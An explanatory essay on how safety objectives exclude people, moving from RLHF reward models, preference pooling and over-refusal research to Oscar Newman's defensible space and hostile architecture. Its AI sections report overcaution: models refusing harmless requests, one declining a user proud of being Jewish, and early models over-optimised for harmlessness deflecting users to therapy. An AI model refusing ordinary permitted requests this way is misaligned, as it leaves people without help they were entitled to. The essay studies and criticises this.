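# When optimizing for one group's safety excludes another

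## What it means for a safety objective to exclude people

A safety objective is the part of a system's goal that rewards preventing harm, as the system's designers or raters defined harm. That definition usually comes from the served group, the people whose safety the measure is for and whose judgments shaped it. But a locked gate, a content filter or a chatbot that declines to answer also affects people outside that group. They can lose access to a place or a service, or their standing as ordinary members of the public. Such a loss is called an exclusion cost. Urban designers have argued about these losses for fifty years. Developers of language models now face a newer form of them, because they train their models on records of people's preferences, and no set of records covers everyone.

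For example, an apartment building might have a camera and a loudspeaker at its entrance, controlled by software. When somebody lingers near the door, the software can do nothing, switch on a light, play a warning or call a guard. Every week the residents watch pairs of short clips and pick the response that made the entrance feel safer, and the software shifts toward what they pick. On cold nights a few people sleep in the doorway, where it is dry and out of the wind. They appear in many of the clips, but nobody asks them to rate any. After some months the software plays a warning as soon as anyone sits down, so the residents feel safer but the people who slept there have lost their shelter.

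The building is invented, but most of its parts are on the market. Security Today's *Verkada Launches AI-powered Deterrence* (2026) describes a product that detects loitering and speaks warnings that can mention a person's clothes. If the person stays, it can sound a siren or call the police. Verkada's customers configure those steps themselves, and the residents' ratings were added for this example. Housing agencies also use cameras at the doors of public housing to control entry and identify people barred from the buildings, according to a University of Michigan white paper (2024).

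### How a system learns from preferences

People often cannot describe a good response but can say which of two they prefer. Records of these choices are called preference data, and the standard way to use them is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They then collect preference data and use it to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which output people would prefer. Finally, they train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

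The reward model rests on an old formula for paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose every possible response has a hidden strength, some positive number. The chance that a judge picks response y over response y′ is then the strength of y divided by the sum of the two strengths. If we write each strength as e raised to the power r, and call r the reward, a little algebra gives the usual form:

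P(y preferred to y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt or situation, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The chance of preferring y to y′ is the logistic function of the difference in their rewards. Equal rewards give a 50% chance. If the reward for y is higher by 1, the chance is about 73%, and if it is higher by 3, about 95%. Adding 10 to every reward changes no prediction because the differences stay the same.

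Nobody can observe r directly, so developers estimate it. They usually take a language model, add an output that gives each response a single score, and adjust the model to make the choices in the data as probable as possible under it. The penalty for each comparison is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is close to zero when the model scores the chosen response far above the rejected one and large when it scores it far below. Training minimises the average penalty over all the comparisons. Each comparison records somebody's choice, so a person who made no choices has no term in the average.

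A comparison also leaves out how strong the preference was and why the person held it, and it cannot separate private taste from a view of the public good, as *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out. If a resident who is terrified of strangers and a resident who mildly prefers a tidy doorway chose the same option, the data would record their choices identically.

Developers then train the language model against the reward model. The language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers often subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The reward model stands in for the human judges during this training, so its scores depend on who those judges were. Anthropic's paper *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from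 Human Feedback* (2022) says that, within the range checked, its scores would predict what users prefer "if they are well-represented by our crowdworker distribution". For other users, the scores still yield a prediction, but nothing guarantees that it matches their preferences.

RLHF is now one part of this stage of training, which Lambert says also includes instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

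### What safety training adds

For the 2022 assistant, Anthropic collected two kinds of preference data. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked for ordinary assistance and chose the better response. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour (red-teaming) and marked the more harmful response. The researchers mostly let the crowdworkers decide what counted as harm. Later that year, in *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic kept human feedback for helpfulness but took the harmlessness judgments from an AI model. Under this method, whoever instructs the judging model, rather than the crowdworkers, decides what counts as harm.

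Developers also fine-tune models directly on harmful requests paired with refusals. According to *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), these requests also contain harmless wording, and the model learns to refuse in response to either kind. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a routine question about stopping a computer program.

A high refusal rate is poor evidence that a model is safe. Over-refusal, where a model declines a harmless request, is a separate failure from harmful compliance, where it produces harmful content on request. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Hasan and Biswas (2026) measured the first as the share of harmless prompts a model refuses and the second as the share of toxic prompts that draw unsafe output. The two rates were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.03) across 21 open-weight models, none of them a current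 frontier system. On one benchmark, Llama-3-8B refused 11% of harmless prompts and complied harmfully with 0.3% of toxic ones, while DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.3% and complied harmfully with 30%. Airavata-7B did badly on both measures, at 41% and 12%.

A model can exclude people and still earn a good safety score. Anthropic's team found that some of its early models recommended therapy to users who voiced any displeasure, and attributed this to over-optimising for harmlessness. The team noted that a reply such as "I can't answer that" is easy to learn and probably does very well on red-teaming prompts.

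Developers have since worked on this. *Jais 3* (2026) describes an Arabic-centred model whose developers took religious and regional prompts it had failed and generated twelve variants of each. Some were rephrased attacks that the model should refuse, and others were benign questions on the same topic that it should answer. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) reports that training models to aim for a safe answer instead of a flat refusal made them more helpful while maintaining or improving safety. However, benign questions can only cover topics that somebody thought to include, which again depends on who took part in the work.

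Over-refusal becomes an exclusion cost when the refusals fall on people outside the group the model serves. A model that refuses one in ten harmless requests from everybody is a nuisance to its own raters as well as to everyone else, so its refusals are not an exclusion cost.

### Absent, outvoted, or shown only as a danger

A reward model can leave out a group's interests in more than one way, and discussions of "unrepresentative data" tend to conflate them. It helps to write the Bradley-Terry formula separately for each person, as Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues do in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026). Each person then has their own reward function, whereas RLHF pools everyone's choices and fits a single one.

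A group is absent when the system affects its members but none of them made any of the comparisons in the preference data. The doorway sleepers are absent in this sense. Absence is also fairly common on a larger scale. Türkoğlu (2026) notes in *Large Language Models* that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, relied on about 40 mostly English-speaking labelers, and that its developers said this group did not represent everyone who would use the model or be affected by it. Including users' judgments would not close the gap completely, since the entrance system affects a person asleep in a doorway who doesn't use it.

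How much it matters that a group is missing from the raters depends on the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes raters who extend the designers' own judgment, raters who supply evidence the designers lack, and raters who have some authority of their own, like a small legislature. If raters only extend the designers' judgment, a missing group reflects a gap in the designers' thinking. If raters supply evidence, the designers are missing facts the group could have provided. The group's complaint is most serious if raters have authority, because the group had no vote on a rule that binds it.

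An outvoted group did take part, but pooling overrides its judgments. A developer can test for this by training a second reward model on the group's comparisons alone and checking whether it ranks responses differently from the pooled one. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with 60 simulated raters, of whom a third liked concise answers, a third detailed answers, and a third technical ones. A single reward model agreed with the best-served group's choices 56% of the time, but with the other two groups' only 41% and 40% of the time. Sorting the comparisons into clusters and training a separate reward model on each raised agreement to 64%, 69% and 73%.

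The experiment is small and should carry little weight as a measurement. The pooled model agreed with the raters 47% of the time overall, which is worse than a coin toss. The groups also had equal numbers of raters, so the paper uses the word "majority" loosely. Still, the experiment illustrates how a group can be outvoted even when no group is missing. Wojtowicz and colleagues cite several other papers in which RLHF gives minority groups too little weight.

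A group may also appear in the data mainly as an example of danger. One way to check is to see whether the prompts that mention the group, regardless of who rated them, come mostly from the examples that teach a model to refuse. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) audited the Anthropic data and found that the words "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the red-teaming half, while "old", "young" and "American" appeared more often in the helpful half. A model trained on such data may learn to treat a group's name as a reason to refuse. Hasan and Biswas record a case consistent with this. A user wrote that Judaism was their heritage and that they were proud to be Jewish, and Llama-3-8B declined to respond, saying that the reply might seem discriminatory. This case alone cannot show what in the model's training caused the refusal.

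These conditions can overlap or occur separately. The sleepers did no rating, and they appear in the clips as the thing to deter. Muslim crowdworkers, though, could have rated thousands of responses in a dataset where the word "Muslim" still appeared mostly in attacks. The distinction matters when choosing a fix, because recruiting more raters does not help a group that will be outvoted when ratings are pooled, and a fairer way of pooling cannot include judgments that nobody collected.

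### Exclusion, error and intent

If the entrance system plays its warning at a resident who is looking for her keys, that is an ordinary error. The residents would mark the clip down, and more data would probably fix it. With the sleepers, however, the system did what its raters preferred. If the harm would remain even with a reward model that predicted its raters perfectly and a system that followed it perfectly, the objective itself excludes people. Otherwise, the harm was an error.

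Over-refusal is harder to classify, since developers do want their models to answer harmless requests. Models refuse some of these requests even when the training data label them correctly. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) found that harmful examples push the model's weights in much the same few directions. On harmless requests that look risky, this combined push aligns better with refusing than with answering. This is a fault of optimisation, and so an error by the developers' own standard. Ratings reveal errors that affect the raters, but the data contain no complaint from an absent group, so an error that affects such a group can last for years.

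*Misaligned by Design* (2025), an economics paper, separates internal alignment, where training produces a model that maximises what its loss function rewards, from external alignment, where the resulting system also maximises the human's expected utility. This distinction only partly helps here, because the entrance system could meet both definitions if "the human" is a resident. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) is closer to this case because it describes harms that arise while "systems perform as designed", although it studies platforms that misread their own users.

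In deliberate discrimination, by contrast, somebody wants the exclusion. ECAM's *Why You Need to Worry about Loitering* (2026), a security company's marketing article, has a section on how to remove a homeless person from a property "humanely". One can ask whether a property owner would still buy the camera system if it stopped intruders but left people sleeping there alone. The exclusion is a side effect if the owner would, and deliberate if not. The camera may behave identically in both cases, so its behaviour can't show which one applies, and the people sleeping there lose the same shelter either way.

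### The claim to test

A system can fully meet its safety objective and still impose a loss on the people it excludes. Fully meeting the objective means doing everything the system's raters or designers counted as preventing harm, with no malfunction and no hidden motive. This is almost obviously possible, since a reward with no term for the sleepers' loss does not reward the software for limiting it. Showing whether it happens in real systems, to whom, and how badly takes evidence. Whether safety required the loss is a separate question, and there are early signs that it often does not. In the benchmark that Hasan and Biswas ran, Qwen-2.5-7B refused only 0.8% of harmless prompts and complied harmfully with 0.2% of toxic ones.

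Cities have the longest record of such exclusion, so the analysis starts there, first with defensible space (housing laid out so that residents can watch over and control the areas around their homes) and then with hostile architecture, such as benches that nobody can lie down on. For a learned system, the first step is to compare the people it affects with the people whose judgments its makers collected. The next steps are to trace how a missing judgment leads to a burden and to measure that burden for each group. If recorded harm falls, the analysis also needs to check for displacement, where harm moves to another place, group or time. The last step is to ask whether the added safety justifies the burden and, if it doesn't, how to change the objective or the rules around the system.

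## Defensible space and the people outside it

The architect Oscar Newman was teaching in St. Louis in the 1960s when a new public housing development there fell into ruin. He came to believe its layout was partly to blame. In *Defensible Space* (1972), he argued that designers could reduce crime by giving residents more control over the areas around their homes, and housing officials in the United States and Britain took up the idea. Newman also recorded how he consulted residents, so readers can check whose judgments shaped his safety measures and who else had to live with the results.

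### Territory, surveillance and image

In *Creating Defensible Space*, a casebook for the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), Newman (1996) sorts the space around homes into private, semiprivate, semipublic and public. A back yard that can be reached only from one house is private. A front yard is semiprivate because it belongs to one family but anyone on the street can step into it. In a three-storey building without a lift, six families might share an entrance and a staircase. In a 15-storey tower, 195 families might share the lobby and the grounds, and Newman counts such grounds as public even though they belong to the housing project.

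Newman's central argument is that a family's hold on a space weakens as more families share it. A few households know one another by sight and can reach an unspoken understanding about what is acceptable on the stairs. Among a few hundred people, nobody is sure what the rules are, so nobody objects when someone breaks them, and residents can't tell a neighbour from an intruder. Newman writes that a family's claim to the space "diminishes proportionally", but he gives no formula, and his argument depends only on the claim weakening as the number of families grows.

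Residents also have to see what is going on. Newman favoured entrances close to the street and facing it, and outdoor areas small enough for a few households to overlook. But people who see trouble may each leave it to somebody else. Aggregate's *Defensible Space and the Open Society*, an essay by Joy Knoblauch (2015), connects this part of the theory to the bystander effect, as studied by psychologists who predicted that witnesses are more likely to step in when it is clear whose job it is. If a stairwell plainly belongs to six families, they know that stepping in is their job.

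In *Defensible Space*, an essay he published in 1995 as US housing secretary, Henry Cisneros writes that Newman assumed most criminals choose places with high rewards and a low risk of capture. A defensible space should therefore look like somewhere an intruder will be conspicuous and have trouble getting away.

Newman also cared about image, meaning what residents and visitors infer from a building's appearance about the people who live there. He thought the stigma of a dilapidated building made residents less willing to defend it. Housing authorities often made this worse by fitting vandal-proof materials so ugly that people vandalised them anyway, then looking for even tougher and uglier ones. In one project he insisted on delicate lamps with glass globes, against the housing authority's judgment, and nobody broke them.

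Defensible space depends on residents being able to tell who belongs. A stranger on the stairs may be a burglar, a tenant's friend, or a man looking for somewhere warm to sit. Newman's designs give residents more reason and more confidence to challenge any of them.

### Evidence from St. Louis and New York

Pruitt-Igoe, a development of 2,740 flats in 11-storey blocks, started Newman thinking. The architects left the ground open for community use and put communal corridors on every third floor. Newman describes lobbies and stairs covered in graffiti, litter and human waste, and women who went out in groups to take their children to school. The project never filled more than 60% of its flats, and the city tore it down about ten years after building it. Carr Square Village, an older and smaller development of row houses across the street, had what Newman calls an identical population but stayed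 full and free of serious trouble throughout.

He gives no figures for how similar the residents were, and the two projects differed in size and age as well as height. A contrast within Pruitt-Igoe is more informative, because the tenants, landlord and neighbourhood were the same. Landings shared by two families were clean and well kept, while corridors shared by 20 families and lobbies shared by 150 were a disaster.

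For a larger sample, Newman used police records from New York City's public housing. The table gives his crime rates by building height. The third column, crime on the grounds and inside apartments, is the total minus the rate for interior public spaces such as lobbies, lifts and stairs.

| Building type | Interior public spaces | Grounds and apartments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walkups (3 floors) | 5.3 | 24.7 | 30.0 |
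| Midrises (6–7 floors) | 16.5 | 24.5 | 41.0 |
| Highrises (13–30 floors) | 37.3 | 30.7 | 68.0 |

Newman's chart doesn't give a unit for its rates. They are probably felonies per 1,000 families, since Cisneros reports related 1969 figures from the same housing authority that way. Cisneros also says that interior public spaces accounted for 37% of crime in highrises and 5% in walkups. This looks like a mistake, because those numbers in Newman's chart are the crime rates for these spaces, not their percentages of the total. The correct shares would be about 55% and 18%.

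The total rises by 38 between walkups and highrises, and 32 of that comes from interior public spaces, roughly as the theory predicts. But a tower also has much more interior public space where crime can happen, so part of the pattern would appear even if residents' feelings about ownership made no difference. Lifts alone accounted for 41% of the felonies in these spaces in 1969, and a three-storey walkup has no lift.

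In Newman's own analysis, poverty predicted crime better than building height did. Across 87 New York projects, the share of residents on welfare correlated at 0.54 with the felony rate, against 0.22 for building height. For indoor felonies the correlations were closer, at 0.51 and 0.36. Moderate-income families with two parents had less crime in buildings of 12 to 30 storeys than low-income families with one parent had in buildings of six or seven. Newman acknowledged this, but argued for concentrating on design because public housing had become housing for the very poor, and a housing authority could change an entrance more easily than its tenants' incomes.

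Newman's 1980 study with Karen Franck covered 73 housing sites in three cities and allowed for income, management, policing and ownership. In his summary, larger buildings raised fear of crime (a standardised effect of 0.38) and community instability (0.39). He lists no figure for the effect of building size on crime itself, but he does list one for the effect of residents' social and economic circumstances (0.32 for crimes against persons). It seems safer to conclude that design affects residents' sense of control than that it determines how much crime they suffer.

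### How Five Oaks drew its boundaries

Five Oaks is a neighbourhood of about 2,000 households just north of downtown Dayton, Ohio. Between 1980 and 1990 its population went from mostly white homeowners to half African American and 60% renters. Drug dealers and prostitutes worked its streets, largely for middle-income customers from elsewhere who thought the adjacent neighbourhood too dangerous. About 35% of its traffic was passing through. When the city planned to close some of the streets, violent crime had risen by 77% in a year.

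Newman met the city's staff first. He asked to meet the departments most likely to object, including fire, rubbish collection, snow removal and traffic, and promised to change anything they found unworkable. A few hundred people then came to a town meeting, and most of the residents voted to let the planning continue.

On his next visit Newman put up large plans that showed every house. Residents used coloured felt pens to mark an X where they lived and draw a line around what they considered their neighbourhood. Newman asked others who lived nearby whether they agreed. Anyone who didn't came up and drew a different line, and this continued until the room reached a consensus, which could take hours. He had decided beforehand that each area should contain three to six streets of similar housing and that cars should have only one way in and out. Volunteer captains had to make sure that every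 household knew about the plan and could help decide where the gates went.

The final plan divided Five Oaks into ten "mini-neighbourhoods" and closed 35 streets and 25 alleys. Cisneros counts 26 alleys and puts the cost at $693,000, funded by a city bond issue. A driver looking for drugs could still enter, but would have to leave by the same opening, perhaps past a police car that a resident had called.

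These meetings had some advantages over the paired comparisons used to train a reward model as a way of collecting preferences. Residents could draw an option nobody had offered them, give their reasons and hear a neighbour's objection. The city also made a real concession to the outvoted residents. Because only about 70% of residents wanted the plan, the city manager promised the others a survey after one year and said the city would remove the gates if a majority wanted that. The city also built simpler gates than Newman had designed, partly because it might have to take them down again.

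Newman did consider several groups of people who had no vote. Before the closures, he asked the highway department whether the main roads around Five Oaks could carry the commuters who would lose their short cut, and its engineers found that they could. The gates stopped only cars, so anyone could still walk down every street. Fire and ambulance crews could open the gates in an emergency. In each case, an official had a professional reason to speak up for the people affected.

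Newman's plan left easy routes for the local hospital's staff, patients and ambulances, but residents changed that part after he left. The hospital's staff objected, and the city tore down the new gates and went back to the original layout. A family that hoped to rent in Five Oaks the following year had no comparable way to complain. The promised survey would not have helped them either, because only residents would have a say in it.

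In his account of Five Oaks, Newman treats dealers, pimps and prostitutes only as a danger to remove. Most readers will not mind this about the dealers and pimps, but the prostitutes are a harder case. Newman writes that in some communities dealers had hooked local teenagers on drugs and pushed some of them into prostitution. Someone in that position might be both a resident the plan should protect and part of the activity it was meant to drive away.

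In other cities Newman met outsiders who did come to meetings. He had the most difficulty in neighbourhoods that were about 70% African American and changing quickly. He found that some opponents there didn't live in the area but hoped to buy a house while prices were falling. He began asking speakers to start by giving their address in the community, which he says "put their criticism in perspective". He also admits that they had a point, because raising property values for owners makes it more expensive for other people to buy in.

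Asking for an address was a way of deciding whose preferences counted. It had some justification, since residents live with the gunfire and prospective buyers do not. But it discounted the people who would bear a burden that Newman himself thought was real. Some Black residents also objected, because they saw the gates as a way of locking them in or out. Newman called their objection understandable, given the history of exclusion in the United States, but believed they were denying themselves a simple way to make their streets safer.

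### What happened after the gates went in

Within a year, through traffic in Five Oaks fell by 67%, all traffic by 36% and accidents by 40%. If commuters made up 35% of the original traffic, the drop in their numbers explains about 23 points of the 36-point fall. The rest must have come from fewer trips to or within the neighbourhood, presumably including trips by the drug buyers.

The police recorded 26% less crime overall and 50% less violent crime, while crime in Dayton as a whole rose by 1%. The fall in violent crime followed a 77% rise, so it left the rate at about 89% of its level before the rise. Neighbourhoods that attract a special programme after a very bad year often improve somewhat anyway. But robbery, burglary, assault and car theft all fell to their lowest levels in five years, which is hard to explain as a return to normal.

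The gates were also only one of several measures. Police raided the dealers once the gates were up, and the city enforced building codes more strictly and offered loans to landlords and first-time buyers. Newman's best evidence that the gates mattered is that earlier police sweeps had cleared the streets for only a week or two, but this time the dealers stayed away.

In the neighbourhoods around Five Oaks, crime fell by an average of 1.2%. The police thought that criminals were unsure where the closed area ended and so avoided its surroundings too. If they were right, this was a small diffusion of benefit, although crime could still have risen in one neighbourhood despite the lower average, and dealers with cars could have gone further away.

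University of Dayton researchers surveyed 191 residents. Two-thirds said the neighbourhood had become a better place to live, and 53% thought there was less crime, while 36% saw no change. Black and white residents gave similar answers, and so did renters and owners. This is some evidence that owners did not gain at the expense of the renters who stayed. House prices rose by 15%, against 4% in the region, and the survey did not include tenants who had already left.

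Newman answers the worry about cheap housing by pointing to the neighbourhood immediately to the west, which had similar buildings, had declined a few years earlier and had received no help. By the time he wrote, every third house was boarded up or gone, and each block had fewer low-income renters than a block in Five Oaks. He argues that letting a neighbourhood collapse keeps it affordable only for a short time. This is a fair reply to anyone who would have left Five Oaks alone, but it does not answer the narrower complaint that the city could have closed the streets and also protected tenants from rising rents.

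### Clason Point

A safety measure can serve people who are not well off. Clason Point was a public housing project of 400 homes in the South Bronx, where elderly white tenants and African American and Puerto Rican families shared open grounds that none of them controlled. Newman asked residents to draw maps of the places they feared. Most marked everything beyond the area next to their own home, especially the central open space. He enclosed half of the public grounds as back yards with six-foot fences and marked off another 30% as front yards with low kerbs. He also added lighting and benches, and let tenants choose the colour of their new walls from samples.

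Tenants planted grass, put up smaller fences of their own and began to sweep the public paths. The project, which had been 30% vacant, filled up and had a waiting list of hundreds. According to Newman, the monthly crime rate dropped from 6.91 to 3.16 per 1,000 residents in the first year. But his separate rates for burglary, robbery and assault before the work add up to 7.63, which is more than his rate for all crime, so some of these figures must be wrong or have a different basis. It is believable that crime fell, but the exact percentages are less certain.

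The share of tenants who felt they had a right to question strangers on the grounds rose from 27% to 50%. Newman counts this as a success, and it surely was one for tenants who had been afraid to walk home. But teenagers from the surrounding streets had also used those grounds to meet, and he does not say where they went.

Some of the exclusion happened among the tenants. Newman had built one large recreation area in the middle of the project, with separate zones for young children, teenagers and the elderly. Teenagers soon took over the old people's benches. Tenants from the far end of the project felt unwelcome, and some of them smashed the equipment. Newman concluded that he should have spread the ten pieces of play equipment across ten places instead of putting them all in one. Dividing shared space in this way works for people who get a part of it for themselves.

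### Critics and replies

Knoblauch cites early academic challenges to the theory, including Bill Hillier's "In Defense of Space" (1973) and R. I. Mawby's "Defensible Space: A Theoretical and Empirical Appraisal" (1977). Newman never defined defensible space in a way that others could measure, so his statistics rely on stand-ins such as a building's height. He had little patience with calls for more proof. Knoblauch describes a 1969 meeting where Erving Goffman, one of the best-known social scientists of the time, dwelt on how badly his profession had failed to predict the decade's protests. Newman replied that architects and administrators had to act while the science caught up.

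The argument became fiercer in Britain, where the geographer Alice Coleman applied Newman's ideas in *Utopia on Trial* (1985). *Alice in wonderland* (Wildblood and Boys Smith, 2017) reports that her small team examined all 4,099 council blocks in two London boroughs and compared their design with the amount of vandalism, graffiti and litter. She also counted children taken into care. Blocks with more storeys, more flats or overhead walkways tended to do worse, and Coleman concluded that design was a main cause. Margaret Thatcher invited her to Downing Street to discuss the findings.

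Hillier and others published papers on what they saw as statistical fallacies in this analysis, according to Vaughan's (2023) review of Loretta Lees and Elanor Warwick's book *Defensible Space on the Move*. Spicker (1987), in *Poverty and depressed estates*, thought the theory was a bigger problem than the method. He argued that poverty was the main cause. Poor tenants could not pay for enough heating to prevent damp, for tools to do small repairs, or for a van to take away an old sofa. He also asked why, if tall blocks were to blame, the expensive towers of the Barbican in central London were not slums.

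Coleman replied to both charges. She said that bad design made problems more probable but did not determine them. On poverty, she argued that pensioners were poor too, yet blocks with more pensioners did not have more litter and damage. Spicker answered that most pensioners had incomes above the benefit level, and that counting children in care was bound to make the elderly look untroubled. He added that councils often housed pensioners and families in different kinds of building. If families with young children mostly go into one type of block, a comparison between types of block is partly a comparison between families and pensioners.

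Newman would have accepted much of this. He too observed that towers work well for middle-income people, and he explained that they can pay for doormen and porters. He and Spicker agreed that money can make up for a poor layout, but differed over whether to change the layout or the tenants' resources. Wildblood and Boys Smith defend Coleman in part, saying that many of her findings, though not all, match later research. Vaughan takes a middle position, summarising what happened on London's Mozart Estate as a case where management and social programmes mattered as much as design.

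Knoblauch raises a different objection, about how defensible space makes people treat each other. She accepts that freedom from violence is a clear improvement, but argues that when fear exceeds the actual danger, asking residents to police their own territory "alienates neighbor from neighbor". She thinks the private, gated world that followed has neither reduced fear nor increased trust.

Newman disputed the charge that closing streets makes neighbours suspicious of one another. His study of closed and open streets in St. Louis found that people on the closed ones knew their neighbours better, and he complained that critics never produced evidence to the contrary. In Five Oaks, 39% of surveyed residents said they knew their neighbours better after the gates went in, and 53% said they knew as many as before. These figures are reasonable evidence against the charge, but they don't measure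 the effect on people from elsewhere, whom residents now find it easier to notice and question.

Vaughan notes that the writer Jane Jacobs, whose work influenced Newman, found more crime in the isolated, less populated parts of social housing than on traditional crowded streets. If passers-by help keep a street safe, closing it removes some protection along with the traffic. Newman's plan for Five Oaks took a middle course by keeping pedestrians and removing cars.

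Cisneros disputed the charge that defensible space belonged with gated suburbs and "fortress America". He wrote that Five Oaks had no high walls and that more than 70% of its residents saw its racial diversity as a good thing. He also claimed that the plan had excluded only criminals, but Newman's admission about house prices suggests that this claim was too strong.

Both men could fairly say that others had distorted the idea. HUD's *Update from "Defensible Space" Pioneer Oscar Newman* says that people had misused it to justify designs that "merely fenced public housing or low-income residents in or out". According to Cisneros, Newman always held that fences should divide the space inside a development, not wall the development off from its surroundings. Managers at Potomac Gardens in Washington, D.C., instead put an eight-foot fence around the buildings. Drug arrests inside fell sharply,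 and crime rose at a nearby housing project.

### From meetings to equipment

Under Cisneros, HUD required housing authorities to assess defensible space at each of their projects before they could receive money from one of its anti-crime programmes. *Crime and the design of residential property*, a critical review of Newman's work, calls defensible space the theoretical foundation of two later movements. These are crime prevention through environmental design (CPTED), which developed in North America, and Secured By Design, a British scheme that sets security standards for new buildings.

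Knoblauch also traces a line from Newman to "broken windows" policing, the doctrine that police should pursue small offences because visible disorder invites serious crime, but she distinguishes between the two. Newman wanted residents to look after their own stairs and streets so that the police would have less to do there, while broken windows policing led to many more encounters between officers and the public.

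Much of what survived was hardware such as bollards, gates and cameras. Urban Omnibus' *Do You Feel Secure?* describes generations of CPTED practitioners who promoted these as deterrents. In Britain, Warwick complains in the preface to her book with Lees that attempts to turn Newman's ideas into design rules have produced "confused territoriality" and "poor doors", the separate entrances that some new developments give their less wealthy residents. Newman thought that street closures designed without the community were often pointless. He spent hours in school halls and hospitals getting people to argue over a map, whereas a property manager can order cameras or bollards without asking anyone.

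## Hostile architecture and the limits of the comparison

Critics use the term "hostile architecture" for objects that stop people from using a public place in certain ways, usually for sleeping, sitting or gathering. Newman relied on residents to watch over their own stairs and streets, whereas metal spikes work when nobody is watching. In *A Classification Scheme for Hostile Design* (2023), the philosopher Robert Rosenberger applies the label to things that people can criticise for closing off uses of public space "in ways that target vulnerable populations". Besides benches and spikes, he includes locks on fire hydrants, which people open in heatwaves to cool off, and litter bins whose lids make it hard to reach in for food or cans.

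### The bench, the spike and the Mosquito

An ordinary park bench is long enough to lie on. Manufacturers can prevent this by putting armrests between the seats, moulding the seats into separate buckets, or sloping the surface. In *Hostile urban architecture*, de Fine Licht (2017) notes that some combine the slope with slippery steel and shorten or omit the backrest. These designs are meant to deter anyone who might sleep there, usually homeless people.

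These changes affect other people in different ways. An armrest can help someone with weak knees to stand up. At Luleå station in northern Sweden, the state-owned property company Jernhusen fitted each bench with seven iron bars, 47 centimetres apart. Its press officer said the bars were mainly for elderly and disabled passengers, but admitted that disorder at the station had influenced the design. A steeply sloped seat has no such benefit, because older passengers have to brace themselves with their legs. When Malmö opened a new rail tunnel in 2010, Sweden's equality ombudsman received a complaint that the platform benches tilted too much for people to sit on them comfortably, or at all. Some owners remove the benches, which de Fine Licht says is often easier and more effective, but this leaves everyone without a seat.

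Property owners fix spikes to ledges, windowsills and the ground in doorways, mostly to keep out people who sleep rough or beg, but the spikes also stop a shopper with heavy bags from sitting down for a minute. Spikes are unusually easy to recognise. A large flowerpot in the same doorway takes away the same shelter but draws far less attention. In 2014, pictures spread online of spikes installed at a spot in London where homeless people had slept, and protests led to the spikes' removal. Rosenberger doubts that all such anger comes from sympathy, since some people may just dislike being reminded that homelessness exists.

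The Mosquito is a small loudspeaker that plays an irritating, high-pitched tone outside shops and in school car parks. Most people can no longer hear such high notes after adolescence, so the sound drives off teenagers without bothering most adults. An American distributor calls it a "simple, safe and benign way to disperse crowds of anti-social youth", but it also affects teenagers who are just waiting for a lift home. Younger children can hear it too, and a parent pushing a toddler past the shop may not know why the child is upset. Unlike a divided bench, which only restricts how people use that bench, the Mosquito affects everywhere within earshot.

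### When is a design hostile, and when is it wrong?

Rosenberger wants the word "hostile" to be an accusation. He worries that a neutral term would put spikes in the same category as cliff-edge fences and level-crossing barriers, which also stop people from doing things. He thinks a design can be hostile even if nobody meant harm. Designers, manufacturers, city buyers and the people who write guidelines for bus stops all shape a bench, and it can shut out rough sleepers even if none of them was thinking about rough sleepers. One bench with armrests takes away one place for a tired person to lie down. If every bench nearby has armrests, the law forbids sleeping on the ground, and guards enforce that law, the person may have nowhere left to go. Rosenberger calls such a combination a "hostile agenda".

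This definition has a drawback. If "hostile" already means that a design deserves condemnation, nobody can ask whether a hostile bench is justified, only whether a particular bench deserves the label. De Fine Licht instead uses the word to describe the objects without judging them, and then asks when people may install them. He thinks they sometimes may, and he considers three common objections: that the designs cause suffering, show disrespect, and violate rights.

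On suffering, de Fine Licht gives the example of a bus stop. In many countries bus passengers are among the poorest people, and many of them feel unsafe when others sleep or beg at the stop. There are probably far more passengers than sleepers. If a divided bench makes the stop feel safer, it benefits a large group of poor people and harms a small one, which most theories that give the worst-off extra weight, but not absolute priority, could approve of. This is a better argument than one about shoppers who find homeless people unsightly, but it only works if the bench keeps people from sleeping or begging there and the passengers do feel safer. De Fine Licht admits that nobody knows how badly the sleepers would fare. Passengers may lose something too, because some are old or disabled and need a proper seat.

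De Fine Licht takes the objection about respect from Kant, who held that we should treat people as beings we can reason with and not merely as instruments. He infers that anyone who wants to install such a device should first have a real conversation with the people it will affect. If the majority still wants the device after hearing the other side, he thinks installing it can be respectful. This condition is demanding, and a shopkeeper who orders spikes without ever speaking to the man in the doorway does not meet it.

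He also argues that nobody has an absolute right to do whatever they like in public, since other people have some claim to sleep at night and to feel safe near their homes. He adds that defensive designs apply to everyone equally and cover only small areas. The equal treatment means little, because a divided bench mainly affects people who have nowhere else to sleep. Anatole France made the same point in 1894 when he mocked the equality of a law that forbids rich and poor alike to sleep under bridges. The point about small areas is stronger, but it depends on most other places staying open, and Rosenberger thinks that in many cities they do not. Much of this dispute is therefore about facts, particularly how many places to rest a city has left.

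### Architectural exclusion and the courts

*Architectural Exclusion*, by the legal scholar Sarah Schindler (2015), mainly argues that the built environment, including roads, walls and bus routes in the United States, regulates behaviour as laws do. A town that passed a law to keep poor people or Black people out of a neighbourhood would have to defend it in court. It can get much of the same result with a wall, a one-way street or a missing pavement, and most people will see these as ordinary features of the place.

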